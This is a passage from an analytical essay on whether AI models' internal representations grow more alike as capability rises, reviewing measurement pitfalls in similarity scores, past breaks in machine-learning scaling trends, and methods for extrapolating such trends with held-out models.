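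Del Rivo expects that whether similarity falls will depend on the kind of concept. For things people perceive, such as dogs and tables, the features people use may be the best ones for predicting whether something belongs to the category. People still have the ancient Greeks' concept of a dog, although they have replaced Greek physics. Del Rivo thinks alien concepts are very likely in physics and mathematics. The same may be true of concepts invented for a particular purpose. Nobody would see a piece of wood as a pawn without having chess in mind, and an AI system could form many such concepts for activities that people have never thought of.

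Finding new concepts takes computation, and using them can be slow. Calculating the path of a cannonball from quantum mechanics, for example, would be absurdly slow. But other advanced concepts make hard problems easy, and Del Rivo expects these drawbacks to matter less as systems grow stronger. A system that learns a better concept can also keep using the old one where it works. For example, a system that has learned general relativity can still use Newton's theory for slow objects in weak gravity, where the two give nearly the same results.

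In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth guessed that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of optimism about AI, basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. Yudkowsky gave a more qualified view in the comments. He expects some overlap between human and AI concepts that serve only to predict the natural world, though he would not be surprised by an AI that thought about electrons differently. He expects a larger mismatch for concepts that concern possible actions, and the largest for those that involve facts about the AI itself. For instance, an AI might have no notion of "easy to understand", because easiness is not a feature of the environment.

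If either view is right, the usual tests would miss much of the fall, because they use photographs, captions and common words, which mostly concern things people perceive. Two models could represent pictures of lighthouses in very similar ways while representing proofs, plans or their own errors in unrelated ways.

### Evidence on similarity to people

An older result from image recognition has the shape of Olah's curve. Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022), in *Do Better ImageNet Classifiers Assess Perceptual Similarity Better?*, tested whether distances inside image classifiers matched people's judgements of which of two distorted versions of an image patch looked closer to the original. Classifiers that were more accurate on ImageNet agreed better with people up to a point, after which agreement fell as accuracy rose. The pattern also appeared when the researchers varied a network's depth,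 width or training time, and some shallow networks with very little training agreed with people as well as networks trained directly on human judgements.

The fall probably depends on the kind of judgement. A classifier gains accuracy by ignoring slight blur or noise, but the people in these experiments had to judge those distortions. Later comparisons on other judgements didn't find a general decline. *DreamSim* (2023) collected judgements about whole images that differed in layout, pose and content, and large modern models such as DINO and CLIP agreed with people much better than the older measures did. The brain comparisons by Gokce and colleagues levelled off but didn't fall. The 2022 result is good evidence that similarity to people can fall on a specific ability as models improve at a different task, but poor evidence of a general fall.

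Adversarial examples show that networks can be similar to each other without being similar to people, because they can share features that people don't use. These examples are images with changes that people barely notice but that cause a network to misclassify them. *Implications and Evidence* discusses an experiment in which researchers altered training images so that only such inconspicuous features still indicated the correct class. Networks of different designs trained on these images did well on ordinary test images, so the features were useful to all of them, though meaningless to people. The post attributes these features to the early dip in Olah's curve, where models still have confused concepts, and says richer data should help. If so, they aren't evidence that similarity falls beyond human level.

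Board games are the best place to look for concepts beyond human level, because programs have been far stronger than people for years. Filan noted that Go players had learned a great deal from the moves of strong programs but, as far as Filan knew, nothing from looking inside them. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues later taught chess players concepts found inside a program. They searched the activations of AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, for directions corresponding to concepts, and kept those that were rare in human games and helped another network choose better moves. They then tested four leading grandmasters on positions illustrating the concepts and showed them AlphaZero's moves to study. All four did better on new positions afterwards.

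This fits Olah's guess that people can, with effort, learn concepts somewhat beyond human level. The experiment shows that people can learn some superhuman concepts, but it doesn't show what share they can learn, because it tested only four players and the researchers had selected concepts that were teachable to another network. If people adopt concepts from stronger systems, their similarity to those systems may rise again after falling.

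### Structure unique to each training run

Larger networks can also grow less similar to one another. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2021) found an exception to the earlier result that wider image classifiers are more alike. In networks that were large relative to their training data, many consecutive layers had almost the same representation, with most of its variation along a single direction. The structure of this block of layers differed between training runs, although layers outside it were often similar across networks of different sizes. Smaller networks also developed such a block when trained on less data.

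One strong direction is enough to lower CKA a great deal, as a small calculation shows. Suppose that two networks agree exactly on 100 uncorrelated directions of variance 1, and that each has one further direction of variance v, unrelated to everything in the other network. Their CKA is then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{100}{100 + v^2},$$

which is 0.99 for v = 1, 0.5 for v = 10 and 0.1 for v = 30. The networks agree on 100 of 101 directions in every case.

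In a 2022 follow-up, the same researchers traced the strong direction behind the block to a small group of images that shared a simple property, such as background colour. The images in this group could change from one training run to the next. The researchers could also remove the block by changing the training. Much of the apparent divergence therefore came from a few inputs that CKA weights heavily. Nearest-neighbour overlap should be less sensitive to such inputs, because a direction that separates a few images from the rest need not change the neighbours of the others.

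Large language models usually train on far more data than these classifiers did, so the result doesn't transfer directly. But it suggests that similarity could fall if developers kept enlarging their models after running out of new data, because the models would move towards the condition in which run-specific structure appeared.

### The decline in the Pythia family

Kutlu found a clear decline in similarity to the vision model DINOv2 as size increased in Pythia, a family of language models all trained on the same text. For each tenfold increase in parameters, CKA fell by 0.022 on single captions of COCO photographs (95 per cent interval 0.019 to 0.024) and by 0.016 on video clips (0.014 to 0.018). The table compares the smallest model (160 million parameters) with the largest (6.9 billion).

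| | Photographs | Video clips |
|---|---|---|
| CKA with one caption | 0.438 → 0.407 | 0.196 → 0.171 |
| Reliability of one caption | 0.669 → 0.606 | 0.399 → 0.350 |
| CKA with all captions averaged | 0.609 → 0.618 | 0.505 → 0.497 |
| Corrected CKA | 0.655 → 0.672 | 0.548 → 0.546 |

Reliability measures how consistently a model represents different captions of the same scene. On the photographs, reliability fell by 9 per cent and the corrected score rose by 3 per cent, which together produce the observed fall of 7 per cent. On video, the fall in reliability accounts for nearly all of the decline. The larger models represent what the captions have in common about as much like DINOv2 as the smaller ones do, but they respond more strongly to the differences between captions.

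The test correctly shows that the larger models' representations of individual captions have become less like DINOv2's representations of the pictures. But the fall is misleading if the question is whether the models represent the scenes in similar ways. A model whose representations capture more of a caption's wording is probably better at predicting text, so in tests with one caption per picture, language models' similarity scores could fall because the models have become more capable.

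The decline is also specific to that model family. Kutlu found that single-caption CKA rose by 0.041 per tenfold increase in size among BLOOM models and by only 0.004 among Qwen2.5 models. About two thirds of the BLOOM increase, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from rising reliability. The narrow intervals account for the choice of test scenes but not for how other families would behave. These results don't suggest that language models in general become less similar to vision models as they get larger.

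### Specialisation and post-training

Today's models may have similar representations partly because developers train them in similar ways. Models trained differently can represent even the same photographs in very different ways, as Kutlu found for DINOv2 and masked autoencoders. If developers started training their strongest models for different purposes, similarity could fall without any model becoming less capable.

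Similarity could even fall while the models learned more of the same things. The two models in the earlier example shared 60 dimensions, had 40 private ones each and scored 0.6 on CKA. If further training raised the shared dimensions to 90 and each model's private ones to 110, CKA would fall to 90/200 = 0.45, although the models would share 50% more dimensions than before. In this example, CKA rises only if the shared part grows proportionally faster than the private part.

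Networks can differ even when trained on the same narrow task. Chan, Lang and Jenner cite a 2023 study by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, who trained small networks to combine elements of mathematical groups. The networks learned different representations, and in different orders, even when they had the same design and were trained on the data in the same sequence. Such a task has several good solutions, and the natural abstraction hypothesis gives the least reason to expect agreement in that situation.

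Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers or actions, could plausibly make models' representations diverge, because developers now use it heavily to teach mathematics, programming and work as agents. The available evidence suggests that it changes representations less than one might expect. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics alone. Training the model to imitate worked solutions shifted its representations substantially and often damaged its other abilities, while reinforcement learning largely preserved both.

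However, this compares a model with its own earlier version, and staying close to that version only loosely limits how far the model can diverge from others. Suppose two companies' base models have a CKA of 0.8, and each model still scores 0.95 with its own base after reinforcement learning. By the same reasoning about angles as before, the two finished models could score anything from 0.29 to nearly 1 with each other. They would score lower if training moved them in opposite directions, and higher if both companies trained on much the same problems and these required the same concepts. Koepke and colleagues' tests of base and post-trained models don't show which happens, because they compared language models with a vision model and not with one another. A direct test would measure the similarity of two models from different developers before and after each went through reinforcement learning.

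### Inputs unlike the training data

Models can also score high on similarity when their representations all contain little information about the input. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly sixty models of molecules, materials and proteins. On structures like those in their training data, the strongest models had similar representations, while weak models differed from them and from one another. Huh and colleagues had found the same pattern for images. On structures very unlike the training data, nearly all the models had similar representations that contained little information about the structures.

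Similarity on unfamiliar inputs could therefore fall because some models improve. Suppose ten models all represent an unusual class of materials in the same crude way, and one of them then learns to tell the materials apart. Its similarity to the other nine drops because it has improved. If the others later learn the same distinctions, similarity rises again. A decline among the strongest models on difficult inputs could be temporary in this way, or it could last. To find out which, researchers would need to check whether the models whose representations diverged had become better at predicting the inputs, and whether the next models to improve developed similar representations.

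## What past breaks in machine learning trends say about extrapolation

The usual case for expecting stronger systems to have more similar representations is an argument from the trend:

1. Among the models that researchers have tested, similarity rose with capability.
2. The relation between similarity and capability is stable, so it also holds beyond the tested range.
3. Much stronger systems belong to the same class as the tested models, so the relation applies to them.
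4. Similarity will therefore be higher in much stronger systems.

The observation that more capable models have more similar representations is roughly right for older models, although it depends on the measure. Extrapolating from it assumes that the relation will hold for models nobody has measured, and that those models will be of the same kind. The relation could change even if developers keep building the same kind of model, or developers could switch to a kind for which it never held. Even if both assumptions are true, the argument supports only the conclusion that similarity will be higher, not that representations will become identical, because the score could keep rising towards a limit below 1.

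Researchers have extrapolated many other trends in machine learning. Several of those trends broke, some for reasons that could also affect similarity scores.

### The compute-optimal exponents

In 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI studied how a developer with a fixed amount of compute should divide it between a larger language model and more training text. Training compute C is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. The team found that the best N grew as C^0.73, which leaves D to grow as C^0.27. By this result, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger but use 1.9 times as much text.

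Several developers then trained very large models on modest amounts of text. In 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size N and training tokens D should both grow as about C^0.5, or 3.2-fold for ten times the compute C. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla clearly beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens with about the same compute.

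*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measures how much compute the 2020 recipe wastes by calculating how much the 2022 recipe would need to reach the same loss. In a simplified case, the part of the loss that training can remove consists of two equal terms, one shrinking as N^(−0.3) and the other as D^(−0.3). After a thousandfold increase in compute, the 2022 recipe leaves 35 per cent of that part and the 2020 recipe leaves 40 per cent. Because its exponent is wrong, the 2020 recipe uses about twice the compute that the 2022 recipe would need to reach 40 per cent.

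Later work traced most of the discrepancy to small models. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, point out that the 2020 study did not count the parameters that convert tokens into vectors. These are a large share of a small model's parameters but a negligible share of a very large model's. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a width of 512, a table of these vectors has about 26 million parameters, roughly as many as eight ordinary layers.

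Porian and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the 2020 result by copying its settings. The raw exponent was 0.88, which Kaplan and colleagues had lowered to 0.73 after adjusting for batch size. One of the copied settings was a warm-up of 1.57 billion tokens, during which the size of the training steps gradually increases. The 2022 recipe uses about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with fewer than about 80 million parameters should have finished training before the warm-up ended. Once Porian and colleagues had corrected the warm-up, counted the output layer's compute and tuned some of the optimiser settings, they got an exponent close to 0.5.

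These errors shrank as model size increased, so they changed the slope of the trend. Model width also changes the slope of similarity trends by inflating CKA, but this error grows with model size.

The 2022 exponents replaced the 2020 ones and may themselves be replaced. Hoffmann and colleagues modelled the removable loss as the sum of one term for model size and one for data. *Skaling* (2026) raises that sum to a fitted power. At the compute of today's largest models, the two laws give optimal numbers of tokens per parameter that differ by up to a factor of 100.

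The 2020 and 2022 studies also seem to differ on how fast the loss falls. Pearce and Song give exponents of 0.057 for the 2020 study and 0.155 to 0.178 for the 2022 study. But the 2020 curve falls towards zero, while the 2022 curve falls towards a floor, which Hoffmann and colleagues put at 1.69. From a loss of about 2.9, ten times more compute lowers the loss by 12 per cent on either curve. A millionfold increase lowers it to 1.3 on the 2020 curve and 1.8 on the 2022 curve. Two laws can therefore give nearly the same short-range prediction even when only one of them includes a limit.

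### Trends that reversed and recovered

Statistics textbooks used to teach that as a model gains parameters, its error on new data falls and then keeps rising, because the model starts to fit noise. Around 2019, several groups, including Belkin et al. and Nakkiran et al., showed that the error often falls a second time, a pattern known as double descent. The error peaks near the size at which the model can only just fit all its training data. A model of that size has essentially one way to fit everything, including the noise, and that fit tends to be erratic. A larger model has many ways to fit the data, and training tends to find a smooth one.

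Extrapolating either the first fall or the rise that followed would have missed the next reversal. The effect is now well established, though it rarely shows up in large language models, which train on most of their text only once or a few times and don't fit it exactly. The effect matters here because similarity drops to zero at the same threshold in Umar and Laio's formula.

A contest in 2022 collected tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones, a pattern called inverse scaling. In one task, the model had to judge whether a bet had been sensible given its odds, but the question also gave the outcome. Larger models went by the outcome more often. Wei and colleagues then tested the eleven winning tasks on models with up to 540 billion parameters and about five times the compute of those in the contest. As models grew, performance fell and then recovered on six tasks,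 kept falling on four and rose throughout on one.

Their explanation was that each recovering task contains an easier, misleading task that models master first. In the betting questions, for example, judging a bet by its outcome is easier than working out the odds. These results are old, and OpenAI's GPT-4 answered the betting questions almost perfectly in 2023. But the results still show that a fall in performance over a tenfold or hundredfold range of model size may be temporary. A decline in similarity may be temporary too.

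### Sudden jumps

On some tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, small language models scored close to zero over a wide range of sizes, and then larger ones suddenly succeeded. A forecaster who had seen only the small models would have predicted that larger ones would fail too. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many such jumps come from the scoring rule. If a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of perfect answers goes from 0.001 to 0.03 to 0.35. A score that gives credit for each correct token rises smoothly instead.

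*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) notes that changing the metric removes some jumps in performance, but others persist whatever the metric.

Neighbour overlap has a similar all-or-nothing rule, because an item ranked eleventh is not counted at k = 10. Suppose that in a gallery of a million pictures, two models share a neighbour only if they agree on eight independent details. If their chance of agreeing on each detail rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the overlap rises from 0.004 to 0.06 to 0.43. The near-zero cross-modal overlap that Koepke and colleagues found in very large galleries is therefore weak evidence that the overlap will stay near zero.

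### How often benchmark scores follow the loss

The cases above are famous because they were surprising, so they can't show how common breaks are. Lourie and colleagues went through all 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. They checked whether performance y followed the usual form

$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b,$$

where x measures how well the model predicts a held-out collection of text. If this form is right, plotting y against the exponential gives a straight line that one can extend. It fitted closely in only 18 tasks, or 39 per cent. The other 28 fell, changed direction, jumped, scattered widely or showed no trend.

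Not all of those 28 are breaks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, a second group of models showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range. The original study covered a wider range and showed a trend. A trend in similarity could be missed in the same way if one looks only at recent models of nearly equal capability.

Small choices of method also changed the shape of trends. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in one study but rose steadily in another that differed in details such as the number of answer options. Changing the text used to measure loss also changed which training data looked better. On HellaSwag, models trained on two different web collections followed the same curve when loss was measured on ordinary web text, but separate curves when it was measured on computer code. A plot of similarity against loss has the same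 weakness, since models trained on different data can fall on one line or several depending on the text used to measure loss.

Lourie and colleagues used models from two existing projects and left open whether better methods would make more tasks predictable. Their figure of 39 per cent describes current practice and can't be used as the probability that any particular trend will break.

### Trends that steepened

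All the cases so far might suggest that extrapolators are usually too optimistic. Recent forecasts of AI capability erred mostly in the other direction.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR finds the horizon where a curve of success against human time crosses 50 per cent, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. In March 2025, METR reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. An exponential fitted those data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR rejected a logistic curve because growth showed no sign of slowing, and because small differences in early data would then give "wildly different asymptotes".

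Growth stayed roughly exponential but sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put it at about 3.6 months by November 2026, which is a tenfold increase per year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's first 2026 update, had already found a tenfold yearly rate and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. Growth had not slowed by November 2026.

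Part of such a change could come from measurement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than 30-minute tasks. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. But this can't explain the recent pace, because the best models already had time horizons of about an hour by March 2025.

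Errors in the human times also affect the doubling time less than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the analysis treats those times. Some changes raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, but none changed the doubling time by more than 10 per cent. Multiplying every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. It changes only if the proportional error varies with task length, for instance if METR hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

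Forecasters who knew about the speed-up still found it hard to judge. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would rise from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year. By early March, a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative. But the interval around that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. The January forecast may therefore have been closer than it looked in March, though the change of tasks prevents a clean comparison.

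In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most had predicted slower progress than occurred. Todd had expected models to solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They solved 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

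Some forecasts have been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40 per cent on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, and the actual result was 40.7 per cent. The median was also fairly close on two other tests, but it was 20 points too low on Cybench, which tests hacking skills. Forecasts one year ahead can therefore be accurate on a test where longer-range forecasts are badly wrong.

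Todd's explanation for the misses is that progress had sped up after 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Todd's forecasts often lay halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. If similarity between language and vision models has flattened, the same reasoning would support extrapolating from the recent flat stretch rather than the older rise. But a single case is weak evidence that recent trends generally persist.

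The steepening may also not extend to other kinds of work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated on METR's scale with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' figures. A trend that continues on one set of tasks can be far off on another. In the same way, similarity on captioned photographs may not predict similarity on proofs or plans.

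There is a further difference between these trends and similarity curves. METR plots capability x against time t, while the projection argument concerns similarity s as a function of capability. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \frac{ds}{dx}\cdot\frac{dx}{dt}.$$

Faster progress makes capability rise more quickly over time, but it doesn't change how similarity varies with capability. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises another METR assessment, which found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. That pace would take models beyond the tested range sooner, but it doesn't show whether they will be more alike.

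### Why a break beyond the data can't be located

A curve that bends more than once needs a more flexible formula than a single power law. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed

$$y = a + b\,x^{-c_0}\,B_1(x)\cdots B_n(x), \qquad B_i(x) = \frac{1}{\big[1 + (x/d_i)^{1/f_i}\big]^{c_i f_i}}.$$

Here x is the quantity that grows (such as compute), y is the score, a is the score's limit and b sets the starting level. With no breaks (n = 0), this is the ordinary power law with a limit. Subtracting a and plotting the result on logarithmic axes then gives a straight line with steepness c₀. Each break contributes one factor B_i, with a position d_i, a change in steepness c_i and a width f_i. A smaller f_i makes the bend sharper. When x is far below d_i, the bracket equals 1, so the break has no effect. Once x is far above d_i, the exponent has changed from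 c₀ to c₀ + c_i.

For similarity, y could be the gap between the score and 1. A positive c_i then makes the gap close faster. A negative c_i makes it close more slowly, or widen again if c₀ + c_i is below zero. Nothing in the formula makes any of these outcomes more likely than the others.

Caballero and colleagues compared the broken neural scaling law, a formula that allows for breaks in a trend, with four simpler formulas on held-out larger scales. It predicted best on 69 per cent of 72 vision tasks and 75 per cent of 20 language tasks. They acknowledge that with enough breaks it can fit almost any smooth curve, so these held-out predictions are the relevant evidence. In nearly all of these tests, however, the data used for fitting already included the region around a break.

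Below a break, the bracketed term in the formula changes y − a by a fraction of roughly c × f × (x/d)^(1/f). The table gives this fraction for c = 1.

| Width of the break | At a tenth of the way to the break (x = d/10) | Halfway (x = d/2) |
|---|---|---|
| f = 0.1 (sharp) | less than a billionth | 0.01% |
| f = 0.3 | 0.01% | 3% |
| f = 1 (gradual) | 9% | 33% |

A sharp break leaves no usable trace in earlier data, and a gradual one leaves a trace proportional to c, which would be tiny for similarity. In the invented five-curve example, the power law with a ceiling of 1 had an exponent of 0.02. If a gradual break doubled this exponent at ten times the largest tested compute, the score at the edge of the data would change by less than 0.002, while scores of comparable models differ by ten times as much.

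Even if a later break left a visible trace in the data, the trace wouldn't show where the break was or how strong it was. With f = 1 and c = 1, a break at ten times the largest tested x lowers y − a at the largest tested x by 9.1 per cent. A break twice as far away and twice as strong (c = 2) lowers it by 9.3 per cent.

Caballero and colleagues demonstrated the limit with small networks that learned to add four-digit numbers. The networks began to improve much faster at about 415 training examples. Each data point averaged more than a thousand training runs, but the researchers could predict the rest of the curve only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples. When they simulated the same curve without noise, they still needed points at 415 examples or more. More careful measurement therefore helps, but it can't replace data from the break itself.

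They also found that data points from before a sharp break are often useless for predicting what comes after it. If the similarity trend had such a break, a long history of rising similarity would add little to a forecast based on the newest models.

### Causes, and which of them apply to similarity

The past breaks have four kinds of cause.

| Cause | Past cases | Counterpart in similarity scores |
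|---|---|---|
| Measurement | the 2020 exponents; jumps under all-or-nothing scoring | inflation of CKA by width; neighbour lists with a fixed k |
| Changed training recipe | faster growth of time horizons | training for mathematics, programming and agent work |
| Ceiling | FrontierMath scores near 100 per cent | captions that omit details; the limited predictability of text |
| Change of regime | double descent; tasks with a misleading easier version; addition | the drop at the threshold where a network can just fit its data |

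Most of the apparent rise in CKA disappeared after calibration, so measurement has already misled people about similarity. Measurement is the easiest cause of a break in a trend to check, because researchers can recompute a score on the same models.

If developers change how they train models, future systems may not belong to the same class as the models used to measure a trend. Past changes in training have had mixed effects on trends. Time horizons, the length of tasks that models can complete measured by how long the tasks take people, kept growing exponentially when developers moved from models that only predicted text to models trained with reinforcement learning to work as agents, but the growth rate changed. A change in training could make models' representations either more or less similar.

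Comparisons between images and captions certainly have a ceiling, but we don't know where it is. A benchmark score cannot pass 100 per cent, so the flattening of FrontierMath scores is unsurprising. When the similarity between two models of different modalities plateaus, it could mean that they have reached their ceiling or that something else has stalled.

A change of regime is the hardest cause of a break in the trend to rule out. A similar change clearly occurs in simplified networks, and image classifiers that were large relative to their data developed structure unique to each training run. Nobody has shown such a change in the similarity of large language models' representations.

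Of these causes, only a ceiling always flattens a rise. The others have produced accelerations, reversals and recoveries as well as slowdowns. Past breaks are therefore a reason to be less confident that similarity will keep rising, but they don't make a plateau the default forecast. Forecasting a plateau is also extrapolation, with a slope of zero, and requires the same assumptions about stability and class.

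### Choosing a reference class

Any estimate of how likely a trend is to hold depends on which earlier trends one counts as comparable. Philosophers and forecasters call this the reference-class problem. Four possible reference classes give different impressions.

| Class | Record |
|---|---|
| Training loss | OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute |
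| Benchmark scores as a function of loss | 18 of 46 tasks followed the usual form |
| Similarity between vision models and brains | Gokce and colleagues' curves held for twelve larger models left out of the fit |
| Similarity between vision and language models | the 2024 line failed for newer models on most capability axes |

Very few past trends closely resemble the trend in representational similarity, so a larger sample has to include trends that differ from one another in ways that could matter.

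Extrapolations of training loss have held up best, but there are reasons not to expect the same of similarity. Training lowers the loss directly, whereas no one trains separate models to resemble one another. The loss is also an average over an enormous number of predictions, so it can fall smoothly even if models learn each fact or skill abruptly, provided they learn them at different times. A benchmark that tests one skill shows the jump. Similarity measured over a thousand varied captions covers more than such a benchmark but averages over far fewer items than the loss, which may be why it looks smoother than many benchmark scores.

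Similarity, like a benchmark score, is a derived quantity. Suppose it depends on the loss L through some function, s = g(L). Then even a perfect forecast of L predicts similarity only if g keeps its shape. Lourie and colleagues found that for benchmarks it often doesn't, and that g can change with the training data or the text used for measuring. Similarity also depends on a second model and a set of inputs, so there are more ways for g to change.

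Cross-modal similarity therefore fits better with derived quantities than with training loss. The brain comparisons show that some derived quantities do extrapolate well, but Gokce and colleagues used many image models with controlled differences in size and data, and their curves had already bent. The 2024 trend had neither advantage. Similarity between two language models that read the same text may be closer to training loss, since the models have the same kind of objective and input. Nobody has yet tested whether a similarity curve fitted to weaker pairs of language models predicts the similarity of stronger pairs.

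A crude calculation gives a sense of how fast confidence should fall with distance. Assume that each tenfold increase in compute has the same unknown chance of containing a break, and that every value of this chance was equally plausible at first. If a trend has held over n such increases, the probability that it holds over m more is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

If a trend has held through three tenfold increases, the probability that it will hold through one more is 80 per cent, but the probability that it will hold through three more is 57 per cent. These figures rest on assumptions too simple for a forecast, but they show why the tested range limits how far one can extrapolate. They are also too high for the trend in vision and language models, which may already have broken.

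### What a theory would add

Unlike a fitted curve, a theory could predict the limit that similarity approaches, which early data determine very poorly. It could also predict how fast similarity rises, so that a slow rise would count as evidence for or against the theory. And it could specify the conditions under which the trend would break, so that researchers could look for a break in advance.

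Double descent shows why such conditions are useful. The curve of error against model size does not show where the second fall will start, but the theory places the peak at the size where the model can just fit its data. A researcher who knows the amount of data can estimate that size before training any model that large. The existing theorems about similarity give limits under strict assumptions. Only Umar and Laio derive a rate and a condition for a drop, and they do so for networks far simpler than today's language models.

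### Forecasting without a theory

Without a theory, the most informative test is to fit curves to the weaker models, predict the similarity of the strongest ones and compare the predictions with the measurements. Holding out the strongest models is important because most models in a random selection would lie between others in capability, and nearly any reasonable curve would predict their similarity.

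The test should also include a simple baseline, such as the average similarity of the strongest models in the fit. If a rising line predicts no better than that constant, the data don't support forecasting a further rise. Repeating the test with several cut-off points shows whether the line predicts poorly at all of them or only after a certain generation of models. Researchers can choose the complexity of the curve in the same way. Caballero and colleagues suggest setting aside the largest few points within the fitting data and keeping the number of breaks that predicts them best. They decide how many of the earliest points to discard by the same method.

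Passing the test supports extrapolating a trend about as far as the test did. If a trend fitted to models with at most a hundredth of the strongest models' compute predicted how the strongest would turn out, that is some evidence about models with a hundred times more compute than the strongest have, but little evidence about models with a million times more.

Several curves will often fit the available data acceptably, so keeping only the best one makes the forecast look more certain than it is. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) instead describes a network trained on a large number of simulated curves, including ones with bends and reversals. Given the start of a real curve, the network predicts a range of continuations. That range still depends on which curves the designers chose to simulate, though the method makes those assumptions explicit.

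A simpler version averages a few formulas and gives more weight to those that predicted the held-out models better. The weights should change less when individual models scatter more widely around the curve. Suppose two curves differ by 0.01 in their predictions for the held-out models, one of them is right, and individual models scatter around it by 0.02. On average, a single held-out model gives odds of only 1.13 to 1 in favour of the right curve, and twenty independent ones give odds of about 12 to 1.

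With few held-out models, the weights stay close to their starting values, and the average doesn't show how widely the curves differ. In the invented example, weighting the five curves equally would give a similarity of 0.30 at the far end, where the curves range from 0.08 to 0.48. The range is then a more useful forecast than the average, and only measurements of stronger models can narrow it.
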